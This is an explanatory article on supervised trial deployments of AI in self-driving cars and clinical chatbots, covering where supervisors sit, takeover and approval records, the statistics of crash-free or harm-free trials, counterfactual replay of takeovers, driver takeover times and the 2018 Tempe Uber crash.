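# Supervised trial deployments of AI on roads and in clinics, and what they show about real-world performance

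## What a supervised trial deployment is

A supervised trial deployment is a small release of an AI system to real users, with a supervisor who watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. Companies that build self-driving cars have worked this way for years, with an employee at the wheel while the car drives itself through ordinary traffic. Hospitals and health companies now do the same with AI systems that question patients, suggest diagnoses or renew prescriptions, with a doctor as the supervisor. In most of these trials, the developer hopes to gather enough evidence to remove the supervisor, or at least to let one person oversee many more cars or patients.

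### How it differs from other tests

In a simulation, a car drives through computer-generated traffic, or a medical chatbot talks with actors who play patients from a script. Nothing that happens has real consequences, and the developer can repeat the same emergency as often as it likes. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which sets out the department's rules for autonomous vehicles, requires a company to test its cars in controlled conditions before it takes them onto public roads. Those conditions must resemble the car's operational design domain, which means the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the driving system should work.

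In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases but its output affects nobody. *Artificial intelligence in context*, a commentary that introduces an international consortium on such trials, lists "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" as other names. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one from Toronto, in which a model read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which kidneys would need surgery. On test images from the original collection, the model reached an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not 90% of the time. On new patients in late 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and at its working threshold the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. Much of the drop came from a difference in file format. The training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs, and when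 the team re-saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. The doctors never saw the predictions, so the errors did not affect any infant's treatment.

For the same reason, a silent trial cannot show what happens when people act on the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent use in laboratories can show how accurate and fast a system is on incoming cases, but not whether it reduces pathologists' workload. A silent trial shows even less about a system that acts step by step. If a car only proposes a lane change, nobody learns how the driver behind would have responded, and if a chatbot never asks its questions, nobody learns what the answers would have been. Silent trials also often measure less than they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 qualifying studies among 891 articles. Most of the 75 reported AUC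 and similar technical scores, and far fewer checked the output against what clinicians at the site had established to be true.

A supervised trial needs a plan to remove the human and a record of how often the human overrules the software. Ordinary use in which a human always makes the decision has no such plan and may have no such record. For example, a radiologist may look at an AI's reading of a scan and then write the report. A Tesla owner may switch on the car's driving software, but Electrek notes that the company holds the driver responsible at all times.

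### Where the supervisor sits

Supervisors' positions vary widely and largely determine which mistakes they can still correct. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Position | What the supervisor can do | Time to act | What the supervisor can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the wheel | Steer, brake, accelerate | A second or two, often less | A bad manoeuvre, up to the moment of impact |
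| In the car with a stop control | Halt the car | A second or two, often less | Only errors that stopping cures |
| Remote | Drive over a data link, or give advice | Seconds less the link delay for driving; minutes for advice to a stationary car | Wrong turns and stuck cars; seldom an imminent crash |
| Watching a conversation live | Interrupt, correct or end it | Seconds to minutes | Most wrong statements, until the patient acts on them |
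| Approving each decision before it takes effect | Refuse or change it | Hours, or as long as the patient can wait | Every error the reviewer notices |
| Reviewing each decision afterwards | Cancel it, call the patient | Hours or days, with the decision already in force | Whatever has not yet happened, such as doses not yet taken |
| Reviewing a sample | Fix the system for later users | Days or weeks | Very little in the individual case |

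A safety driver is a supervisor who sits in the driver's seat and can steer and brake immediately. Under California's rules, this person is called a "test driver" and is expected to monitor the road, the vehicle and the driving system at the same time. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 44 feet, or about three car lengths, during one second of hesitation.

A safety monitor is a supervisor in the car who can stop it but usually does not sit at the wheel. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, its employees rode in the front passenger seat with a finger ready on a stop button. Electrek judged this less safe than having them in the driver's seat, but tolerable on slow city streets. On a highway, stopping the car in a fast lane can create a new danger. When the service expanded to highways that September, Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat. In January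 2026, monitors rode in a separate chase car behind robotaxis that had no Tesla employee inside, according to The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (2026). By June, a monitor was riding in the passenger seat of a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, according to The Next Web's *Tesla starts testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (2026).

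The California DMV distinguishes between remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver steers and brakes the car in real time. A remote assistant never drives, but gives the car information or a new goal when it meets a situation it cannot handle. An assistant who responds only when the car signals for help cannot protect against a mistake the car has failed to detect. Companies keep using remote assistants after they remove the safety driver, so cars described as "driverless" usually still have human support.

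In medicine the supervisor usually has more time. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had a doctor follow each patient's text chat with Google's diagnostic system AMIE by screen share, then correct any errors with the patient straight afterwards. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, compare this oversight to the close supervision of trainee doctors seeing patients. It requires a doctor's full attention for every chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a less demanding arrangement in simulated consultations, where the AI took the history but gave no individual advice until a doctor had reviewed the case and authorised the advice.

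Utah's prescription renewal pilot, which uses an AI system from the company Doctronic, moves through the last three positions in the table. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a physician first approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and in the second phase a clinician reviews each one soon after it is issued. After that, doctors check a random sample of about 10%, as Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes. A sample of that size has about a 90% chance of missing any single error, but it is more likely to catch one that repeats. If the same mistake occurs 20 times, the chance of sampling at least one instance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, though most of the affected patients will have their tablets by then.

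### Takeovers and approvals

A takeover is the moment when a human assumes control of a task the AI was performing. Until then, the AI's actions go ahead by default. When the AI needs approval before its actions take effect, nothing happens until a person agrees. A safety driver who glances at a phone may not correct the car's next mistake in time, whereas a doctor who neglects the queue of prescription renewals leaves patients waiting for their medicine. If the doctor approves renewals without reading them, the AI's mistakes can reach patients too.

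Approval also produces a different kind of record, with a yes or no for every decision. This record gives an agreement rate, which is the share of AI decisions that a reviewing human would also have made. In the first five months of Utah's pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement rate doesn't measure how often the system is correct, because the doctor and the system can make the same mistake, and when they disagree, the doctor may be wrong.

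Supervised driving gives no such verdict on each decision. An hour without a takeover may mean that the car drove well, or that the safety driver missed an error that happened to do no harm. After a takeover, nobody knows what the car would have done next. Many takeovers are precautionary, made to be safe when the AI might have coped alone. California long required companies to report every disengagement, meaning any switch from automated to manual driving during a test. It dropped the requirement in 2026 because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, such counts "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Some engineers use counterfactual simulation, a computer replay of a takeover, to estimate what would have happened without it.

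Trials in clinics add two more kinds of event. In a safety stop, a supervisor ends an AI conversation because it met a criterion set in advance. Brodeur and colleagues set four criteria, including serious distress caused by the AI and a request from the patient to stop. In an escalation, the AI itself passes a case to a human. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), for example, requires Doctronic's system to escalate when a pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Escalation counts include only difficulties that the AI recognised.

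### The ladder of stages

Developers usually run their trials in stages: a silent trial, then full supervision, reduced supervision, a small unsupervised release and a wider release. Before moving to the next stage, a system must meet a condition called a stage gate. To pass it, a company may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

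The stages of testing vary by field. Young, Duvall and Lott (2025), in *Automated Ride Hailing*, place self-driving companies on a scale that runs from the laboratory through a closed track and a closed road to public roads, first with a safety driver, then with a closed pool of riders, then open to everyone. California requires companies to test with a safety driver and then without a driver before they can apply to offer commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which is about choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, proposes two rounds of tests on existing records, a silent trial, early use by clinicians, a randomised trial and surveillance after release. No stage of the heart-drug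 proposal shows how the AI performs alone, because it ends with AI-assisted prescribing, whereas the road stages end with driverless cars.

Supervision is only one of the restrictions that change as a deployment expands. Tesla began in Austin with about ten cars in the south of the city, running from 6 a.m. to midnight, with restrictions in bad weather and riders by invitation, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. Many of those riders were prominent online supporters of the company, which matters when interpreting early user ratings. Tesla's first unsupervised release was also small. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that in early 2026 a few cars without monitors joined a fleet that otherwise still had them. Medical trials instead restrict which patients and drugs the system handles. Brodeur and colleagues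 took adults with a single non-emergency complaint, excluded known pregnancy and mental health problems, and paused after ten patients to read every transcript. Doctronic's system may renew only drugs on a fixed list, for at most 90 days at a time, and may not start a new treatment.

A good trial record applies only under the limits in place when the developer achieved it. The record is harder to interpret when several limits change at once, as they did when Tesla added highways and moved its monitors to different seats on the same day.

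### One invented system on the ladder

Suppose a group of clinics builds an assistant that exchanges text messages with adults on blood-pressure tablets and adjusts their dose.

In the silent trial, the assistant reads the notes of nurses' telephone calls as they come in and proposes a dose that nobody treating the patient sees. The developer learns how often the assistant agrees with the nurses, say 90% of the time, and finds technical faults, such as readings that arrive in the wrong field, but learns nothing about how patients talk to the assistant.

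Full supervision starts with 200 patients at one clinic, on weekdays, with one drug. A doctor watches every chat and must approve every dose. The doctor makes three safety stops and six other takeovers, in which the doctor finishes the chat by hand, and the assistant escalates 14 cases. That leaves 177 proposed doses. The doctor approves 168 of them, an agreement rate of 95%. This rate somewhat overstates how well the assistant performs, because the 23 excluded cases were probably the hardest. No patient is harmed, but this doesn't show whether the nine doses the doctor refused would have been safe, because no patient received them.

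The next stage covers 1,000 patients at three clinics, and a doctor reviews each new dose within a day of issue. Takeovers and safety stops disappear from the data because nobody is watching the chats any more, and a reader who saw only the counts could mistake this for progress. The trial still records agreement rates and escalations. It also begins to record injuries, as two patients faint after a dose that the reviewing doctor would have refused but saw a few hours too late.

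The small unsupervised release covers 500 patients, and one chat in ten is checked afterwards. It provides data on escalations, the agreement rate for the checked chats, complaints, and any injuries patients report. In the wider release, to 40,000 patients, there are enough falls and hospital admissions to compare with a human benchmark, which is the rate of crashes or errors among people doing the same task under comparable conditions. Here, those people are nurses who adjust doses for similar patients. User ratings are collected from the first live chat onwards, though patients can judge courtesy and speed far better than they can judge a dose.

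A trial that took a self-driving car through the same steps would record takeovers instead of the safety stops recorded for the assistant, and crashes instead of fainting. It would mostly lack agreement rates, because nobody judges each steering decision.

### Why developers use real users at all

Real users do things that no script contains. Patients differ in how they express themselves, how much they understand about health and how anxious they are, and Brodeur and colleagues argue that trained actors do not fully reproduce this. In their own study, two conversations turned to pregnancy or mental health, which the study excluded, because the patient wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart. An actor would have presented the scripted complaint. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review of silent trials, also warns in Adelaide University's *Calls for global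 guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another. An unsupervised release would expose the same surprises, but in a supervised trial someone is ready to limit the harm to users.

That protection also affects the evidence, because a safety driver who brakes in time prevents a crash that would have been recorded, and a doctor who refuses a dose prevents a fainting fit. A clean record therefore reflects the performance of the AI and its supervisor together. It is hard to work out how much can be learned from it about how the same system would perform unsupervised.

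## How much a short supervised trial can prove

A short trial often ends with no recorded injuries. The supervisor may have prevented some, but even if the supervisor never stepped in, a few hundred conversations or a few weeks of driving would include too few cases for rare harm to show up reliably.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose every case carries the same unknown risk p of harm, and the outcome of one case doesn't affect the others. A single case goes well with probability 1 − p, and n cases all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that would give a 5% chance of n cases without harm, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

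This shortcut is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The upper limit on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. Brodeur and colleagues recorded no safety stops in the 100 AMIE chats, which by the same rule is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%.

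The true rate may be far lower than 3 in 100, or even zero. The bound means only that a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. It assumes the cases are independent. If 20 patients had five chats each, and a certain kind of patient always confused the AI, the 100 chats would amount to closer to 20 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 14%.

An upper bound can mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. A clinic might have to choose between an AI with 100 harmless chats and a telephone service that harmed 100 of its last 10,000 callers. The upper bound on the AI's rate of harm is 3% and the service's recorded rate is 1%, so a clinic that compared the two numbers would reject the AI without any evidence that it was worse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in this way,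 and recommends a best estimate that uses everything known about the risk.

### Miles without a crash

American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, used a rate of one per 526,000 miles, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about one per 476,000. At one per 500,000, a car that drives as well as a human averages 0.1 crashes in 50,000 miles, the distance the California DMV now requires of light vehicles in each phase of testing. That car has about a 90% chance of finishing the distance without a crash. The chance is still about 61% for a car that crashes five times as often, and about 37% for one that crashes ten times as often.

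Driving 50,000 miles without a crash therefore does little to distinguish a good car from a bad one. Someone who initially thought a car was equally likely to be as good as a human driver or five times worse should be about 60% confident after such a trial that it is as good as a human. A single crash would be stronger evidence, making the same person about 77% confident that the car is five times worse, though a car as good as a human would crash at least once in about one trial in ten.

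By the rule of three, a car must drive 1.5 million miles without a crash to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it is safer than a human driver. A car exactly as safe as a human would average three crashes over that distance, so it would fail the test 95% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a car would need to be about 13 times safer than a human driver.

A fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated this from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, using the formula C = 1 − Rⁿ, where C is the level of confidence, R is the chance of completing a mile without a death, and n is the number of miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same test for reported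 injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one. Google's whole fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the analysis, and had been in 11 crashes.

Those distances assume that nothing goes wrong. If a fleet's death rate were close to the human one, it would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, long enough for 96 deaths, to estimate that rate to within 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles. The human rate may also change in the meantime. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

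In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini agrees that RAND's conclusion holds when an assessor's only evidence is the distance driven without an accident. Most replies to RAND therefore look for other evidence.

### Evidence beyond clean miles

One option is to count events more common than deaths. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes how Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks after 7.1 million miles. Human drivers would average fewer than 0.1 deaths over that distance, so comparing deaths would have been useless. But the cars' rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower than the human rate, and their rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower.

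Estimating deaths from crashes requires assuming that the AI's mishaps have the same profile as those of human drivers, as Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out. In the RAND figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. An AI with half as many crashes, but one death for every 87 of them, would kill as many people. The AI's mix of crashes does seem to differ from that of human drivers. Over 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, so other types must make up a larger share of the crashes that remain.

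Engineers also learn about a car's safety before it reaches the road, from simulations and checks on its backup systems. Assessors can use Bayesian statistics to combine that knowledge with the road record. They start with a prior, which states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test, and update it as results arrive. But when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a prior in full detail.

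Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask much less of the assessor in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the engineering goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the least favourable one. If the record contains no deaths, that prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the engineering goal and the other 10% at a death rate just worse than the human one.

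The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe and needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. Each mile without a death raises the odds very slightly, because a safe car is slightly more likely than an unsafe one to drive a mile without a death. The odds have to rise by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles, about a quarter of RAND's distance. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

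Prior evidence can greatly reduce the driving needed, but only if it is already very strong. A clean trial of 50,000 miles would raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to about 90.005%, so nearly all of the final confidence would come from whatever justified the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, might justify that initial confidence, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods.

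Deaths during testing increase the number of miles needed under every method. Koopman and colleagues calculate that, to show that it meets a benchmark of about one fatal mishap per 85 million miles, a fleet would need 403 million miles in total after one such mishap and 535 million after two. The conservative method can require more miles than a standard Bayesian one. To support a claim of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles even with the 90% prior, compared with 1.15 billion for a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

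A regulator could also ask the more modest question of whether a fleet will be safe for a limited period ahead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of a deployment to such a prediction. The fleet's exposure stays small at first, and the predictions improve as safe driving accumulates. A short trial still supports only a weak prediction. If all crash rates were equally plausible at the outset, 50,000 miles without a crash would give only a 50% chance that the next 50,000 would also be crash-free. After a million crash-free miles, that chance would be about 95%.

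### Harm that the supervisor prevents

All of these calculations treat the record as the AI's own and leave out the supervisor. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the observed failures include the AI's failure rate multiplied by the share that the supervisor fails to correct. Supervision can also cause harm of its own, as when a safety driver brakes hard for no good reason and the car behind runs into the test car. If the AI alone would cause harm at rate f, the supervisor misses a share m, and supervision adds harm at rate s, then the observed rate is:

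h = fm + s

Rearranging gives f = (h − s)/m. Suppose a supervised fleet has 2 crashes per million miles, the same as human drivers, and supervision itself causes 0.2 of those 2 crashes. The table gives the expected crash rate without the supervisor.

| Share of failures the supervisor misses (m) | Crashes per million miles without the supervisor (f) | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 0.9 times |
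| 50% | 3.6 | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 9 | 4.5 times |
| 10% | 18 | 9 times |
| 5% | 36 | 18 times |
| 1% | 180 | 90 times |

The same crash record could come from a car slightly better than a human driver or from one 90 times worse. Supervision can also make the AI look worse than it is. If supervision caused 1.5 of the 2 crashes and the supervisor missed half of the AI's failures, the AI alone would have 1 crash per million miles, half the human rate.

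Counting takeovers narrows the range of plausible values for f, the rate at which the AI would cause harm without supervision. Suppose an AI would harm 30 of 100 patients if left alone, and a supervising doctor misses one failure in ten. The trial might record only three injuries, but the doctor would also have stepped in about 27 times. A trial with no harm is much stronger evidence of safety if it also had no takeovers than if it had dozens. With neither harm nor takeovers, the rule of three applies almost directly to f, as long as any harm the supervisor missed would have been discovered later. If there were takeovers, someone has to work out how many of them prevented harm.

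That is one reason m is rarely known. A supervisor's misses usually become visible only when they cause harm, and successful interventions are mixed in with precautionary ones. A developer could measure m by planting errors. This is fairly easy in a queue of prescriptions that a doctor must approve, but on a public road it would create real danger.

The value of m depends on how the AI fails as well as on the supervisor. Suppose that 90 of an AI's 100 failures develop slowly, and the supervisor misses 1% of them, while the other 10 are sudden, and the supervisor misses half. Overall, m is about 6%. If engineers then fix all the slow failures, m rises to 50%, although the supervisor is as alert as before. Koopman and Osyk add that supervising can become harder as an AI matures. If f fell from 20 to 10 crashes per million miles while m rose from 10% to 30%, the crashes that got past the supervisor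 would rise from 2 to 3 per million miles, even though the AI would crash half as often without a supervisor.

Crash rates from San Francisco may show safety drivers masking the failures of self-driving cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that self-driving cars with safety drivers crashed about as often per mile as human drivers. Without safety drivers, Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human benchmark, while Cruise's crashed far more often. Frequent software failures that safety drivers usually caught would explain Cruise's result. But the supervised figure pools several companies, so it does not show how Cruise's own cars performed with safety drivers aboard.

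### Replaying the takeovers

Counterfactual simulation is used to estimate which takeovers prevented a crash. Suppose a fleet has 2 crashes and 300 takeovers, and 8 of the takeovers appear to have prevented a crash when replayed in simulation. If supervision caused neither of the real crashes, the AI alone would have had about 10 crashes over the same distance, so m was about 20% (2 of 10).

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo simulates what would have happened without a takeover. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and sensor recordings just before the takeover, and runs the driving software forward from there. Engineers check whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user. If so, they replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person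 would have reacted. If the two still touch, the engineers estimate how severe the contact would have been. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact.

The replacement step matters because other people were reacting to what the supervisor did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never brakes. In the replay, the test car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives through it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

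Researchers can only guess how quickly that driver would have braked. For simplicity, the published Waymo results used models that give one fixed response to each situation. If nine out of ten drivers would have reacted in time in each of 50 takeovers, a model of a typical driver would predict no crashes, a model that allowed for slow drivers would predict about five, and a model of an unusually slow driver would predict 50. Schwall and colleagues call their simulations "informative, but not definitive".

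Replays are more credible over a few seconds than over longer periods because errors about how people respond have less time to build up. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, limit their study to roughly the first second, when other road users have little time to react. They tested two AI models that generate video of what a car would see if it drove differently. In one example, a red car had pulled out of a side street in the original drive. Given only the earlier footage and a new path for the test car, one model produced a plausible street with no red car, because it had no information about what happened next. Supplying the later footage recovered much of what was missing.

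Zhang and colleagues had to score the models in a simulator, where they could run the same scene twice with different actions, which is impossible on a real street. For the same reason, Salako and Muhammad caution that a safe outcome after an intervention does not show that the intervention was necessary. They also point out that if the logs behind such judgements count failures without separating needless braking from missed hazards, the logs can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

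In a medical trial, a two-second replay can't show what would have happened if a doctor hadn't stopped a chat, because that depends on what the AI would have asked next, how the patient would have answered, and what the patient would have done that evening. A panel of doctors can at best give an opinion on whether a refused dose was dangerous.

### What a sample of decisions misses

Reviewers who check only a sample of cases may miss a fault entirely. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 1-in-200 chance of containing a certain fault, and doctors review 100 of them at random. Each reviewed decision has a 99.5% chance of being free of the fault, so the chance that all 100 are free of it is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The review therefore has only about a 39% chance of finding the fault, although the full set probably contains about five instances.

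That figure assumes that doctors recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it four times out of five, the chance of finding one instance falls to about 33%. A single instance may also look like an isolated slip, and the chance that the sample contains two or more is only about 9%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one instance, the doctors would have to review about 600 decisions. This number comes from rearranging the rule of three to divide 3 by the fault rate of 1/200.

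Reviewers can find a fault with far fewer reviews if they know which cases to check. If the fault affects only patients who take a particular pair of drugs, checking every such patient might take five reviews instead of 600. But this works only for dangers somebody has thought of, so a trial still needs random checks for the rest.

### New software and easy cases

The calculations so far have assumed that the same system handles every case. Developers usually keep improving their software during a trial, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that the failure rate may then not be constant. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, 10,000 on each of five software versions, the pooled record puts the upper bound on its crash rate at about one per 17,000 miles. But the company wants to release the latest version, and that version's own 10,000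 miles put the upper bound at about one per 3,300.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that each version needs some road testing of its own. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the earlier evidence an assessor can keep, since discarding all of it seems wasteful when an update is small. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance their 90% prior required. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. A long run of improvements does not justify certainty about the next update, because any single update can make a system worse, and nobody may notice until the next failure.

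Developers can replay old takeovers with new software, but the results will probably make it look better than it is. Schwall and colleagues used the version running at the time of each takeover. They thought testing newer software on the 2019 takeovers could be misleading, because that software had benefited from the lessons of those events.

The people in a trial may also be easier to treat than the people the system is meant for. Patients in Brodeur and colleagues' trial had to speak English as their primary language, be enrolled in the clinic's online portal and use a device other than a phone. These limits are reasonable for a first trial, but they exclude some of the patients most likely to struggle with a text chat.

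If an AI harms 0.5% of straightforward patients and 4% of difficult ones, its overall harm rate is about 0.7% in a trial where 95% of patients are straightforward, but 1.9% in a wider population where only 60% are. Researchers can correct for this by estimating each group's rate separately and weighting it by the group's share of the wider population, but they need enough difficult patients. If a trial of 100 patients includes only five difficult ones and none of them is harmed, the harm rate for difficult patients could still be as high as 45%.

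Changing routes raises the same problem. Waymo's cars in the 2020 study drove in part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour, and driverless operation stopped for heavy rain and dust storms. Zhao and colleagues treat a move to another city much like a software update, so reaching 80% confidence that the new city is no more dangerous would again take about 170 million extra miles. The human benchmark must also match the route. In the San Francisco comparison, every group, including the human drivers, had at least 14 crashes per million miles, about seven times the national rate of police-reported crashes. Differences in which crashes were counted may explain part of that gap, but a car could have a crash rate far above the national figure and still be as safe as the human drivers around it.

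## Whether supervisors take over in time

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice that the AI is going wrong, decide to step in, and act in time. Failing at any step raises m, the share of dangerous failures that the supervisor doesn't stop. Researchers have timed drivers taking back control in more than a hundred experiments, mostly in simulators, and have tested doctors by planting errors in the AI advice they receive. Few of the participants were professional supervisors, so the results only partly apply to real trials.

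### How long a takeover takes

In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. An alarm then sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 180 feet in that time.

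People took longer to take over when they had more time to respond, so some of the delay reflects a lack of urgency. Takeover time averaged 2.25 seconds in the most urgent scenarios, such as a collision at most eight seconds away, and 2.14 seconds in tests where participants had to watch the road throughout, as safety drivers do. In studies that compared people with and without a phone or other device in their hands, holding one added 1.33 seconds on average.

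Practice made participants about a second faster at their second takeover, so trained safety drivers should be quicker than most volunteers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, probably by the companies' own test drivers. These takeovers took 1.14 seconds on average, and individual manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

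The simulator averages and the manufacturers' averages both leave out the worst cases, in which the person never took over and there was no response time to record. Even among people who do react, a few are much slower than the rest. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers with nothing else to do averaged 2.58 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.97. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in twelve would have needed more than four seconds.

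Most of the experiments also gave participants an alarm. A safety driver often gets none, because an AI that has misread the road doesn't detect its mistake. In studies that tested both conditions, an alarm shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds on average, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger reduction of 65%. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) notes that researchers have paid less attention to takeovers that drivers start themselves. It found that drivers' responses varied more in those cases.

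Without an alarm, the safety driver also has to judge whether the AI is about to act. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary truck at 45 miles an hour. If the AI brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it has to start about 220 feet away. A safety driver who brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, can start as late as 95 feet away. The car travels between those two points in 1.9 seconds. A safety driver who becomes concerned only when the AI fails to start braking would therefore stop in time if they reacted in 1.14 seconds, the real-car average, but would hit the truck if they took 2.72 seconds, the simulator average.

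### Attention and the Tempe crash

These times assume that the driver is watching. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews research on automation complacency, or watching an automated system less closely than it requires. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails, because they learn from its long run of good performance that looking away does no harm.

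On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a route that Uber's fleet had covered some 50,000 times. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had completed three weeks of training, had supervised that route 73 times and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

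A camera inside the car showed that the supervisor was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | Where the safety driver was looking |
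|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and labelled her a vehicle | Down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stand still or travel along the next lane | Down |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Down |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Down |
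| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back its brakes | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | At the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control as the safety driver turned the wheel, at 39 miles an hour | At the road |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, and with it the evidence that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers routinely encountered them.

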